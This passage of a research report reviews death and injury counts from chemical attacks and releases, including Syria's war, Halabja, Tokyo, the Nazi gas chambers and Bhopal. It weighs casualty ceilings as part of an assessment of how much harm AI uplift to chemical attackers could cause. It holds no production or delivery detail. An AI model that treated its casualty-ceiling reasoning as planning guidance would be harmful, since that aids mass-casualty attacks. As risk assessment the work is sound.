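The two main datasets come from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, and the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), a monitoring group founded in 2011. GPPi's *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks and accepted 336. SNHR published its count in *Between Pain and Agony* (2024).

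| | GPPi | SNHR |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 23 December 2012 | 23 December 2012 |
| Attacks | 336 | 222 |
| Share attributed to the government | About 98% | 98% (217 attacks) |
| Share attributed to the Islamic State | About 2% | 2% (5 attacks) |
| Deaths | 188 from chlorine alone | 1,514 from all agents |
| Injured | More than 5,000 from chlorine alone | 11,212 from all agents |

GPPi has more attacks mainly because it combines many sources, including doctors, rescue workers, UN investigators and SNHR itself. *Methodology* (Lütkefend and Schneider, 2020) explains its rules. To include an attack at the lowest level of confidence, GPPi needs one primary source, such as a medical charity, or two secondary sources, such as news outlets. The highest level requires confirmation by international investigators or agreement between several good sources. By the time the paper was published, GPPi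 had accepted 349 of 519 reports.

Researchers also have to decide where one attack ends and the next begins. GPPi suggests treating munitions that land within a kilometre and two hours of each other as one attack. If the time and place are unclear, researchers merge possible attacks into one. The 2013 attack on Ghouta appears as two entries, one for each side of Damascus, although most writers treat it as a single event.

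Both datasets probably miss some attacks. Few people could report from areas under the Islamic State, where GPPi suspects that the government used gas repeatedly in 2016 and 2017. An attack that injures nobody also leaves less evidence than one that injures many people. But some accepted reports may be mistaken, since smoke and dust can cause the same breathing problems as chlorine.

GPPi uses SNHR's data, so the agreement on who was responsible is less independent than it looks. GPPi also sorted attacks into groups with similar features, established who had carried out a few well-documented cases in each group, and applied the answer to the rest. This is reasonable when only one side has aircraft, but a mistake about one of the well-documented cases could affect dozens of others.

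Schneider and Lütkefend write that chlorine accounted for at least 89 per cent of all attacks. Yet they describe the April 2018 attack on Douma, the last in their list, as at least the 227th with chlorine since August 2013, and 227 is only 68 per cent of the total of 336 attacks. The 89 per cent figure seems to be chlorine's share of attacks with an identified agent.

The Syrian American Medical Society, a charity that supported hospitals in opposition areas, had documented 161 attacks by early 2016, with 1,491 deaths and 14,581 injuries, according to the German broadcaster DW. That is more injuries than SNHR recorded over a much longer period. Human Rights Watch (2018) drew on seven sources and used the lowest estimate of injuries when they disagreed and it had no confirmed number of its own.

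The totals also change as monitors learn more. The Syrian Network for Human Rights' *The Syrian People Have Suffered More Than Any Other Globally* (2019) gives 1,472 deaths and 9,989 injuries for 222 attacks. Five years later, the network still counted 222 attacks but had added 42 deaths and more than a thousand injuries. Some of the 42 people may have died later of their injuries, and relatives may have been slow to report others.

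### Most of the deaths came from three attacks

SNHR's figures average 6.8 deaths per attack, but few attacks were near this average. Pandora Report (2023), a biodefence newsletter, reproduces SNHR's regional figures. The government's 71 attacks in Rural Damascus, the province around the capital, killed 1,249 people, or about 18 per attack. Its other 146 attacks killed 265 people, fewer than two per attack.

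A single attack, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, killed at least 89 of those 265. Without it, the average outside Rural Damascus falls to 1.2 deaths per attack. GPPi's chlorine figures are similar, with 188 deaths in at least 227 attacks, or 0.8 per attack.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of SNHR's toll for Ghouta, which lies mostly in Rural Damascus. If the province's smaller attacks killed 1.2 people each on average, as they did elsewhere, they would account for about 80 of the 1,249 deaths. Douma accounts for another 43, which leaves about 1,100 for Ghouta. On this estimate, the attacks on Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Douma caused about four in five of the deaths SNHR recorded, but made up roughly 1 per cent of the attacks.

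### Ghouta, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit opposition-held suburbs east and south-west of Damascus. Within three hours, three hospitals had received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve agent poisoning, according to the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons*. The aid organisation Doctors Without Borders, which supported the hospitals, reported that 355 of the patients died.

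Published death tolls range from a few hundred to more than 1,400. The *Los Angeles Times* article "U.S. toll for Syria higher than others'" compares the American figure with those of Britain and France.

| Who gave the number | Deaths | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| French intelligence | At least 281 | Deaths confirmed from public videos |
| British intelligence | At least 350 | A minimum |
| Doctors Without Borders | 355 | Patients who died at three hospitals |
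| United States | 1,429 | A preliminary total from several kinds of intelligence |
| French intelligence | Up to 1,500 | The highest number consistent with its models |

The low figures are minimum counts, because videos and hospital records both miss some of the dead. France gave both 281, a confirmed minimum, and 1,500, the top of an estimate. The British figure of "at least 350" is consistent with the higher American one.

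The American number is harder to judge because officials refused to disclose how they reached it. AP reported that the American assessment as a whole drew on satellite and signals intelligence, activists, government sources and social media. The figure, 1,429, is exact, which suggests it came from a list or a sum of local counts. The administration was asking Congress to approve military strikes at the time, so it had a reason to favour a high number, though it warned that the figure would change.

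SNHR's records suggest that 1,429 is too high. If Ghouta had killed that many people, only 85 of the 1,514 deaths SNHR recorded would be left for all the other attacks in the war, and Khan Shaykhun and Douma alone killed at least 132. The number of children differs even more. The United States counted at least 426 dead children at Ghouta, while SNHR recorded 119 in all 71 attacks in Rural Damascus. SNHR may have missed whole families who left nobody to report them, but it would have to have missed a very large number to explain the gap.

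The death toll was therefore probably around 1,000, and perhaps a few hundred higher. Ghouta was still the deadliest chemical attack since Halabja, which killed at least twice as many people.

### What the UN mission established

A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström had arrived in Damascus three days before the attack to investigate earlier allegations. It reached the first site, in the south-western suburb of Moadamiya, five days after the attack. Sniper fire delayed the team on the way, and it had only about 90 minutes at the site. It later spent five and a half hours in the eastern suburbs.

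The team interviewed more than fifty survivors and health workers and took samples from patients and the ground. The United Nations' *Final report* (2013) acknowledges help from laboratories in five European countries. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, the team found "clear and convincing evidence" that chemical weapons were used against civilians, including children, on a relatively large scale.

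The evidence was better for the eastern suburbs than for Moadamiya. At least one laboratory found sarin in 14 of 17 environmental samples from the east. None of the 13 samples from Moadamiya contained sarin, though three contained related substances. The team noted that people had brought munitions to the sites and might have tampered with evidence. That possibility makes the objects found there less reliable as evidence, but tampering with them wouldn't explain the sarin in patients' blood and urine.

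*U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (Global Issues, 2013) explains that the mission did not say who was responsible because it had no authority to do so. The mission also did not establish how many people died. Writers who cite the UN mission for a death toll or for the Syrian government's guilt are therefore citing the wrong investigation.

The UN mission's final report also covered six other allegations. The mission could not corroborate one at Bahhariyeh, near Damascus, whereas GPPi accepts three attacks there in 2013, including one the day after Ghouta. The UN and GPPi may not be referring to the same event, but GPPi's lowest standard of proof is clearly easier to meet than the UN's.

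### Who was responsible for Ghouta

The Syrian government blamed foreign fighters and their backers, and its state news agency said the reports were false and meant to distract the UN team. Assad argued that using chemical weapons there would defy elementary logic. Russia called the attack a provocation by rebels who wanted to draw foreign powers into the war, and dismissed the first UN report as one-sided. The timing made these denials somewhat more plausible, since the government had little to gain from gassing suburbs near the hotel where UN inspectors were staying.

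The evidence against the government is much stronger. The White House reported intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed that government forces had used chemical weapons and worried that inspectors would find evidence. It did not publish the intercepts, so outsiders could not check them. But Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) found that the available evidence strongly suggested the government was responsible.

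In 2014 a separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile, along with the expertise and equipment to handle large amounts of chemical agent safely. The commission relied on the Sellström mission's evidence and did not visit the sites. Sellström thought the government's explanations of how rebels might have obtained sarin were poor.

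The commission also linked Ghouta to an earlier attack in Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, where sarin killed about 20 people in March 2013. It found that the sarin used in both attacks had the same distinctive characteristics. The government blamed rebels for the Khan al-Asal attack and asked for a UN investigation, but GPPi attributes both attacks to the government. The attribution is less certain for Khan al-Asal because the government controlled the area where the people were killed.

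After Ghouta, the United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a deal with Russia under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. By August 2014 the declared stockpile had been removed and destroyed. However, 184 of the 217 government attacks in SNHR's count came after the Security Council endorsed the deal in September 2013.

### Khan Shaykhun and Douma

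On 4 April 2017, an air attack with sarin hit Khan Shaykhun, a town in the north-western province of Idlib. The opposition's health authority reported at least 89 people killed and more than 541 injured. Other counts include 100 or more killed and as few as 300 injured.

The OPCW confirmed that victims had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance. In October 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Assad had called the attack a fabrication, while Russia had suggested that Syrian aircraft hit a rebel chemical store or that someone set off a device on the ground. The team considered several such explanations and rejected them, partly because the damage fitted a bomb dropped from the air and because impurities in the sarin matched Syria's former stocks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended that November.

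The Douma attack came a year later, on 7 April 2018, at the end of a siege of the opposition-held suburbs east of Damascus. Two chlorine cylinders hit residential buildings, and at least 43 people died. Estimates of the number injured range from about 100 to 650. The attack may account for nearly a quarter of the chlorine deaths in GPPi's data.

Syria and Russia said that rescue workers had staged the scene. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached its finding that chlorine was probably used, and leaked documents brought their objections wide attention. In January 2023 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team reported that it had examined the staging claim and found no evidence for it. The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and it identified 43 dead.

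"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Lütkefend and Schneider quote the OPCW's definition, which requires enough reliable information for an objective and ordinarily prudent observer to reach the conclusion with reasonable certainty. The inspectors' complaints are a reason to read the earlier technical work carefully, but they do not explain how 43 people died.

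In three reports between 2020 and 2023, the investigators attributed five attacks to the government, a small share of the hundreds in the two datasets. For most of the others, attribution relies on the work of local monitors and on GPPi's comparison with better-documented cases.

### How chlorine spread fear

Chlorine is far less deadly than sarin. In GPPi's data, it killed 188 people and injured more than 5,000. Fewer than 4 per cent of casualties therefore died, about the same share as among Iranian gas casualties. After Ghouta, foreign donors also paid for protective equipment and training for Syrian doctors and rescuers, which probably saved lives, although nobody has measured how many.

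Even so, the attacks frightened many more people than they injured. Families had learned to hide underground from shells and bombs, but basements gave no protection from gas. Schneider and Lütkefend also describe false alarms, in which hospitals mistook people with ordinary breathing difficulties for gas victims and began emergency procedures that disrupted other care.

Much of the chlorine fell on towns far from the fighting. During a rebel offensive in Idlib in 2015, only three of 58 chlorine attacks hit contested areas. Schneider and Lütkefend interpret this as collective punishment, meant to make life in opposition areas unbearable so that residents would leave or turn against the rebels. The five towns hit most often suffered a quarter of the attacks in the dataset.

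The siege of the eastern suburbs in 2018 shows how a few chemical attacks can have a large effect. Rescue workers counted more than 23,000 projectiles and only 19 chlorine attacks, but nearly all survivors said fear of gas was widespread. Many remembered the use of sarin in 2013. An activist from Douma recalled people calling gas a merciful death because it would at least leave the body whole.

Douma surrendered the day after the 7 April attack. A resident who took part in the negotiations said fear of another attack had increased the pressure to give in. More than 21,000 fighters and civilians then left Douma for northern Syria, and nearly 68,000 left the besieged area as a whole.

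Chlorine was not the main reason people fled the city, which was already close to defeat after years of hunger and bombardment. More than half of Syria's population left their homes during the war, mostly because of conventional violence. Surveys found that refugees from neighbourhoods with violence and loss were up to twice as willing to accept a settlement with the government, but this result covers all kinds of violence. The evidence that gas added to the pressure comes mainly from interviews, and is persuasive for Douma, where surrender followed quickly, but weaker for the country as a whole.

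Deaths are therefore a poor measure of what these attacks achieved. A small group could also spread fear with chlorine, but driving the population out of a region took an army, as it had in the Anfal.

### The Islamic State's mustard gas

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014, also used mustard gas. GPPi lists attacks in 2015 on Hasakah and Tall Brak, in north-eastern Syria, and on Marea, north of Aleppo. SNHR counts five attacks by the group, with 132 people injured and no deaths. All five on its list are in Aleppo province, so it leaves out the two north-eastern attacks.

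International investigators blamed Islamic State for two attacks on Marea, on 21 August and 1 September 2015. In Iraq, the group used mustard gas against Kurdish soldiers in 2015 and against the town of Taza in 2016. The Taza attack injured hundreds of people and killed at least one child.

The Islamic State controlled cities, had a large income and commanded thousands of fighters, so it had far more freedom to operate than Aum. Yet its known mustard attacks killed very few people. This supports the view that money and territory do not give a group the chemical capability of an established state. Reporting from the areas it ruled was poor, but most of its chemical attacks hit places outside its control, where victims could reach hospitals and investigators.

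### After the fall of Assad

Weeks before rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the OPCW's director-general told member states that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declared stockpile remained open and involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. Assad's government had controlled inspectors' access to sites and witnesses, but the new government has let them work much more freely.

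In early 2025, after Assad's fall, medical workers who had publicly denied that a chemical attack took place in Douma told reporters that his officials had pressured them to deny it. Russia had relied on witnesses like these to argue that the attack was staged. Their new accounts weaken that argument considerably, though witnesses may also feel pressure to agree with a new government.

The search for weapons has also led to a discovery connected with the old programme, which OPCW inspectors confirmed in May 2026. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) cites the discovery as evidence of Syria's progress. *Syria, OPCW examine progress in dismantling deposed regime's chemical weapons legacy* (Attal, 2026) reports that in October the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, met the minister for emergencies, Raed al-Saleh, in Damascus to discuss the remaining work. Al-Saleh used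 to lead the White Helmets, the rescue workers whom Russia had accused of staging attacks.

In November, Dallafior praised Syria's cooperation, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Ibrahim and Attal both write for the state news agency, which denied the Ghouta attack in 2013 and now has an interest in making the new government look good. But Koblentz, an American academic, also describes important progress.

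Trials have moved more slowly. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) summarized a criminal complaint over Ghouta that draws on witnesses, the UN mission and intelligence reports. French judges issued arrest warrants in 2023 for Assad, his brother Maher and two other officials. France's highest court cancelled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he had immunity as president when it was issued. Judges then issued a new one because he was no longer in office. Assad fled to Russia, so his arrest is unlikely.

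Lack of money is now a more immediate obstacle to destroying what remains. Koblentz writes that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December, and the OPCW may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

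Other governments have committed money specifically to the OPCW's work in Syria. The largest recent contribution is Germany's pledge of €1.4 million (Hadawe, 2026). Denmark contributed over €800,000 (Alsaidi, 2026), the UK €585,000 (Ali, 2026), and Spain €300,000 (Alsaidi, 2026). Together the four come to about €3.1 million, while the gap in the OPCW's budget is about €21 million.

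## Mass deaths from chemicals outside weapons attacks: the Nazi gas chambers and Bhopal

Histories of chemical weapons usually leave out the largest mass murder by poison gas, in Nazi Germany's gas chambers, and the deadliest chemical accident, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. The gas chambers would meet the purpose test in today's treaty, since murder is not a permitted purpose, but historians generally treat them as part of the Holocaust rather than chemical warfare. Bhopal does not meet the test because it was an industrial accident. Both cases help to show what a casualty ceiling depends on.

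### The Nazi gas chambers

The first victims of the gas chambers were people with disabilities. Between January 1940 and August 1941, officials of the Nazi "euthanasia" programme murdered 70,273 adult patients with carbon monoxide, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Killing Centers*. From December 1941 the regime operated killing centres in occupied Poland, mainly to murder Jews. The regime murdered about 2.7 million Jews at five of these centres, out of six million murdered in the Holocaust, according to the same museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* The Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *Basic information on Auschwitz* gives slightly different numbers for most of the centres.

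| Killing centre | Gas | Victims (US museum, Jews only) | Victims (Auschwitz museum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auschwitz | Hydrogen cyanide | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 Jews |
| Treblinka | Carbon monoxide | About 925,000 | About 800,000 |
| Belzec | Carbon monoxide | About 435,000 | About 450,000 |
| Sobibor | Carbon monoxide | At least 167,000 | 180,000 |
| Chełmno | Carbon monoxide | At least 167,000 | 150,000 |

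German forces shot some of these people rather than gassing them, and about 100,000 of the Jews who died at Auschwitz were registered prisoners, many of whom also died in other ways. Probably around two and a half million Jews were murdered with gas at the five centres, more than 25 times the usual estimate for all gas deaths in the First World War.

These totals are more reliable than most counts of chemical attacks, because the perpetrators kept records of the transports that took people to the killing centres. The Treblinka Museum's *Number of victims* shows how much such evidence matters. In 1945 the writer Vasily Grossman estimated three million deaths at Treblinka from the capacity of the gas chambers and the time the camp had operated. Zdzisław Łukaszkiewicz, who made the first scholarly study, counted 156 transports of about 5,000 people each and arrived at 780,000. Grossman's figure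 was several times higher because he had in effect estimated how many people the camp could have killed.

The SS killed captive victims in closed spaces and did so repeatedly over years, so the limits on an open-air release did not apply to these murders. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, only about 300 prisoners survived Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, almost all by escaping during uprisings. The death toll depended mainly on how many people the German state and its collaborators could seize and deport.

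The gas chambers are therefore a poor guide to how many people a small group could kill with a chemical, so they should not count towards an estimate of the harm that AI uplift could lead to. But they disprove the claim that chemicals cannot kill millions of people. A defender of the bounded-harm argument has to limit that claim to releases among people who are not captive.

### Competing death tolls for Bhopal

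Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a factory in Bhopal. The factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. People woke choking and unable to see. Many died at home, in the streets or in hospital over the next three days.

Published death tolls range from about 2,000 to more than 25,000. The main ones count different things:

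| Deaths | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| About 2,500 | An early estimate that its authors call conservative |
| 3,926 | Deaths certified by August 1991 |
| 5,479 | Cases compensated as deaths by October 2022 |
| Up to 10,000 | The highest of several estimates for the first few days |
| 15,342 | Cases compensated as deaths, plus death claims accepted only as injuries |
| More than 22,000 | Estimated premature deaths up to 2024 |
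| Close to 25,000 | Survivors' groups' estimate in 2011 |

The lowest figure in the table comes from Dwivedi, Prabhakar and Jain, in *Health Effects of the Toxic Gas Leak*, the technical report of the Indian government's main medical research body. The city's medico-legal institute received 731 bodies that December, but many of the dead were never taken there.

The official death toll from Bhopal has risen slowly. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India and Others v. Union Carbide Corporation and Others* (2023) traces it from 2,660 in 1988 to about 3,000 in 1989, 5,295 in 2010 and 5,479 in 2022. A statement to the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house of parliament (1991), gives 3,926. The increase partly reflects later deaths and partly the time it took to decide claims. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, a 2005 review, still gives more than 3,800.

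Officials have also used a much higher death toll. A campaigner complained to Rediff (2011), an Indian news site, that the state government had given the Supreme Court a toll of 5,295 in one case and 15,248 in another. *Compensation to Bhopal gas victims* (Sarangi, 2012) gives the higher toll as 15,342 and presents the gap as evidence that the government was playing down the disaster.

Compensation records explain most of the gap. In *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Victims* (2010), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, the government reported that it had paid 5,295 claims as deaths and another 10,047 that families had filed as deaths but adjudicators had accepted only as injuries. These add up to exactly 15,342, so the higher number seems to include every death claim that led to a payment, whether or not the adjudicators accepted that gas had caused the death.

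Some of the 10,047 may well have died of gas poisoning, since it is hard to prove the cause of a death years later, but others probably died of something else. Neither official number is a medical finding, and the true death toll could easily lie between them.

### Deaths that the official count may have missed

Campaigners give good reasons to think the official count is too low. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster* points out that some families died together, leaving nobody to file a claim. The count also misses deaths among the hundreds of thousands who fled the city that night. The charity cites witness accounts of 25,000 to 30,000 immediate deaths, but describes these accounts as anecdotal.

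Sarangi, who works at a clinic for survivors, adds that in 2010 the government funded pensions for 5,000 women widowed by the disaster. If only 5,295 people had died, nearly all of them would have to have been married men. This is a strong objection to the official count if the pensions went only to widows of people included in it. But the 1991 statement to parliament mentions only 881 widows, so the later scheme may have used a broader definition.

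The best evidence on deaths after the first day comes from a long-term study that the Indian Council of Medical Research began in 1985. Its researchers chose neighbourhoods at random, registered the residents and recorded deaths until the end of 1993. Van Meter reanalysed the results in *Delayed Mortality Related to the Bhopal Gas Disaster, 1984-1994* (2016) and found that the gas caused about 727 extra deaths between 4 December 1984 and the end of 1986, mostly in the worst-hit area and especially among children under ten. Van Meter found no clear excess after 1986.

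Nobody has reliable data for 3 December, when most of the victims probably died. Adding the 727 later deaths to the early estimate of 2,500 gives about 3,200, with some double counting. That total is reasonably close to the 3,926 certified deaths. But the researchers registered residents between January and March 1985, so they could easily have missed families who had already died or left.

Sarangi uses the same long-term study but reports a very different number, 12,167 deaths by 1993. For both this and Van Meter's estimate to be right, more than 11,000 people must have died on the first day, which is higher than almost all estimates. Part of the difference could come from the mildly affected area. Van Meter found death rates there similar to those in unexposed parts of the city and used both areas as the comparison group. About 417,000 people lived in the mildly affected area, so even one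 extra death per thousand people each year would add more than 400 deaths a year, and the sample might have been too small to detect them.

The highest totals include deaths over several decades. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths in the twenty years after the first few days. Amnesty International's *India* (2024) estimates more than 22,000 premature deaths overall. Survivors' groups estimate nearly 25,000, relying partly on a state research centre's finding that the gas was still killing at least one person a day in 2000. But one death a day from 1994 to 2011 would add only about 6,500 to Sarangi's 12,167, bringing the total to less than 19,000.

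The Bhopal leak most likely killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people in the first few months. Later deaths may have raised the total well above that, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Counts for Halabja (3,200 to 5,000) also cover mainly early deaths, so early deaths are the fairest basis for comparison. On that basis, the Bhopal accident killed about as many people as Halabja, the deadliest chemical attack on a town, and possibly more.

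### Half a million people exposed

The Indian Council of Medical Research grouped the affected areas of Bhopal by their death rates in the first few days. By its figures, 32,476 people lived in the severely affected area, 71,917 in the moderately affected area and 416,869 in the mildly affected area. That makes about 521,000 people, or more than 60 per cent of the city's population. If the official death toll is right, about 1 per cent of them died.

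The pattern fits the casualty model, in which a cloud reaches many people but gives most of them a low dose. Four in five of those exposed lived in the mildly affected area. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used deaths to draw the boundaries between areas, but the later follow-up also found most of the extra deaths in the severely affected area.

Nobody measured the doses people received at Bhopal. *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* describes how an international medical commission tried to estimate them a decade later. Models of the gas cloud were very imprecise because there was too little local weather data, so the commission asked people how far from the factory they had lived, how long they had been exposed and what they had done during the leak. Dwivedi and colleagues report that people who shut their doors and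 windows, or covered their faces with wet cloth, had much milder symptoms.

Compensation claims are a poor measure of exposure. The Lok Sabha's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2003) records 1,029,515 claims, more than Bhopal's population in 1984. By October 2022 the authorities had compensated 572,697 cases of death or injury, more than the estimated number of people exposed. They classed 92 per cent of these cases as minor injuries and only 5,125 as permanent disabilities.

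The official count of permanent disabilities is probably much too low. Sarangi writes that fewer than 8 per cent of the claimants doctors examined had the three main medical tests. Most claimants had to rely on medical records they had never received. A survey of one neighbourhood directly opposite the factory found that officials had classed 91 per cent of residents as only temporarily injured.

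Sarangi also cites hospital records of 502,686 people with chronic illness 18 years after the leak. The gas made fewer people than that chronically ill, because many adults develop a chronic illness anyway. Dwivedi and colleagues confirm that survivors had lung, eye and digestive problems long after exposure, but the research council reported that illness declined over time.

The death tolls for Bhopal usually exclude lost pregnancies. About half of the women in the first three months of pregnancy miscarried, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, and the stillbirth rate tripled.

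In 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million, or about $820 for each case of death or injury compensated by 2022. The settlement was based on an estimate of about 3,000 deaths. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused the government's request to increase the amount.

### Chlorine transport accidents

Most industrial releases kill far fewer people than Bhopal did. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, a study of 105 major industrial accidents between 1971 and 2010, lists 28 in the 1980s and describes only Bhopal and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster as exceptionally severe.

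Railway accidents that release chlorine can kill few people or none. In January 2005, two trains collided in the small town of Graniteville, South Carolina, and one of them released more than 50 tonnes of chlorine. Nine people died. About 550 went to hospital with breathing difficulties, and doctors admitted 75 of them. A rail accident at Macdona, Texas, had killed three people the year before. When a train carrying chlorine derailed in Mississauga, near Toronto, in 1979, more than 200,000 people left their homes and nobody died.

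The chlorine attack in the US planning scenarios kills 17,500 people, nearly 2,000 times as many as died at Graniteville. Deaths make up 15 per cent of its casualties, compared with less than 2 per cent at Graniteville. The 15 per cent figure is close to the death rates among unprotected soldiers at Ypres and Bolimów in 1915, so it is not absurd, but it is much higher than in a typical accident.

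These accidents do not show that the planners were wrong. Accidents happen wherever something fails, often where few people live, while planners choose a severe case. A few accidents with low tolls, such as Macdona and Mississauga, are also a poor guide to rare disasters like Bhopal.

Graniteville and Bhopal also show that the death toll depends on more than the amount of gas released. More gas escaped at Graniteville than at Bhopal, but Bhopal's death toll was hundreds of times higher. The two chemicals differ in toxicity, and far more people were in the path of the gas in Bhopal.

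Macfarlane's limit of a few thousand deaths, even in ideal conditions, looks too low for industrial quantities, because the Bhopal accident may have exceeded it. Aum's failure to produce sarin on an industrial scale suggests that a small group would find it difficult to make or obtain so much of a chemical, and Bhopal is not evidence that one could. Any casualty ceiling depends on the chemical, the amount released, the number of people exposed and their chance of escape. For tens of tonnes of a very toxic gas in a crowded city, the ceiling is at least several thousand deaths.

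## The casualty record as a whole

Death tolls from the main chemical attacks since 1915 range from fewer than ten to tens of thousands, partly because some totals cover a few hours and others cover years. The table gives the lowest and highest published estimates, including some that the evidence does not support. It excludes the Nazi gas chambers, because the victims were captive, and Bhopal, because it was an accident.

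| Case | Attacker | Unit | Deaths | Injured | Evidence on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1915–18 | Most of the warring states | War | 18,000–91,000 | 0.5–1.2 million | Good for Britain and the US, poor for Russia |
| Ypres, 22 April 1915 | Germany | Release | 800–5,000 | About 4,000 | Fair |
| Bolimów, 31 May 1915 | Germany | Release | 1,101–6,000 | About 7,800 | Good (army archive) |
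| Iran–Iraq War, 1981–88, Iranian victims | Iraq | War | 260–25,000 | 20,000–100,000 | Poor |
| Sardasht, 28 June 1987 | Iraq | Release | 130 | About 4,500 | Fair |
| Other attacks on Iraqi Kurds, 1987–88 | Iraq | Campaign | 580–950 | Unknown | Fair, but incomplete |
| Halabja, 16 March 1988 | Iraq | Release | 3,200–7,000 | 7,000–10,000 | Good for the minimum only |
| Matsumoto, 27 June 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | Release | 7–8 | 140–600 | Very good |
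| Tokyo, 20 March 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Release | 12–14 | 3,800–6,200 | Very good |
| Syrian civil war, from 2012 | Almost all by the government | War | About 1,500 | 10,000–14,600 | Fair |
| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | Syrian government | Release | 281–1,500 | At least 3,200 | Fair |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Syrian government | Release | 89–100 or more | 300–541 | Good |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian government | Release | 43 | 100–650 | Good |

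Several of the highest figures are almost certainly wrong. Iran more plausibly lost 1,000 to 6,000 people to gas, and the tolls at Ypres and Bolimów were probably not far above 1,000 each. With those corrections, Halabja is the deadliest single attack, with 3,200 to 5,000 deaths, followed by Ypres, Bolimów and Ghouta with about 1,000 each.

Comparison tables can repeat wrong casualty figures as well as correct them. One table from SGR, a British organisation of scientists, relies partly on Wikipedia and gives about 20,000 deaths for Iran.

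### What the cases have in common

States carried out every attack in the table that killed more than 14 people. The four deadliest single releases all hit people with little or no protection. Halabja accounts for at least three-quarters of the deaths in the documented attacks on Iraqi Kurds, and three attacks account for about four-fifths of those in Syria. In the First World War, by contrast, no single attack accounted for more than a small part of the total.

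The share of casualties who died was about 0.25 per cent in Tokyo, 3 per cent at Sardasht and at least 24 per cent at Halabja. Some of this variation comes from different ways of counting the injured, so injury counts are much harder to compare between attacks than death counts.

### Ethiopia, China and Yemen

Three other campaigns belong in the record, but their death tolls are too uncertain for the table. Italy used mustard gas against soldiers and civilians when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The most familiar figure, 15,000 casualties, comes from a Soviet estimate and does not separate the dead from the injured. Italian governments denied or played down the attacks for decades.

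Japan used chemical weapons in China between 1937 and 1945. Chinese accounts usually give about 2,000 uses and 10,000 deaths, which would be five deaths per use. Japanese forces destroyed many of their records at the end of the war, so the total is hard to check.

Egypt used gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, and estimates of the number killed by it are usually around 1,500. Egypt denied using gas, but Red Cross doctors who examined victims in 1967 concluded that they had been gassed.

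These campaigns could add more than 10,000 deaths to the record, but Halabja remains the deadliest well-documented single attack.

*Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a systematic review, found 121 uses of chemical weapons since 10,000 BCE, with at least 2.9 million deaths and 2.1 million injuries. Injuries far outnumber deaths in nearly every chemical attack on record, so the death total almost certainly includes the Nazi gas chambers, which makes it less useful as a measure of harm from chemical attacks.

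### Ukraine and Sudan in late 2026

Far more chemical attacks have been alleged in the war in Ukraine than in any other current war. By November 2026, Ukrainian authorities had documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using chemical munitions, according to Ukrainian National News (2026). Most allegations concern riot control agents. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that CS, a type of tear gas, had been used there (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026).

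That finding did not cover chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using it, and Dutch and German intelligence services made the same accusation in 2025.

In November 2026, a Ukrainian investigation assisted by the OPCW blamed Russian troops for a 2024 tear gas attack. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards. This makes tampering less likely, but it does not independently establish that Russia was responsible.

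Russia's envoy said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The envoy also told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian forces using toxic chemicals. Officials from 34 countries and the EU urged Russia to stop using tear gas, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

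Few people have died directly from the gas. In July 2025 the Dutch defence minister linked at least three deaths to it and said that more than 2,500 wounded Ukrainians had reported symptoms. Ukraine had counted about 9,000 attacks by then, or about one known death for every 3,000 attacks. The true effect is probably larger, because gas can force soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire, and nobody would record those soldiers' deaths as gas deaths.

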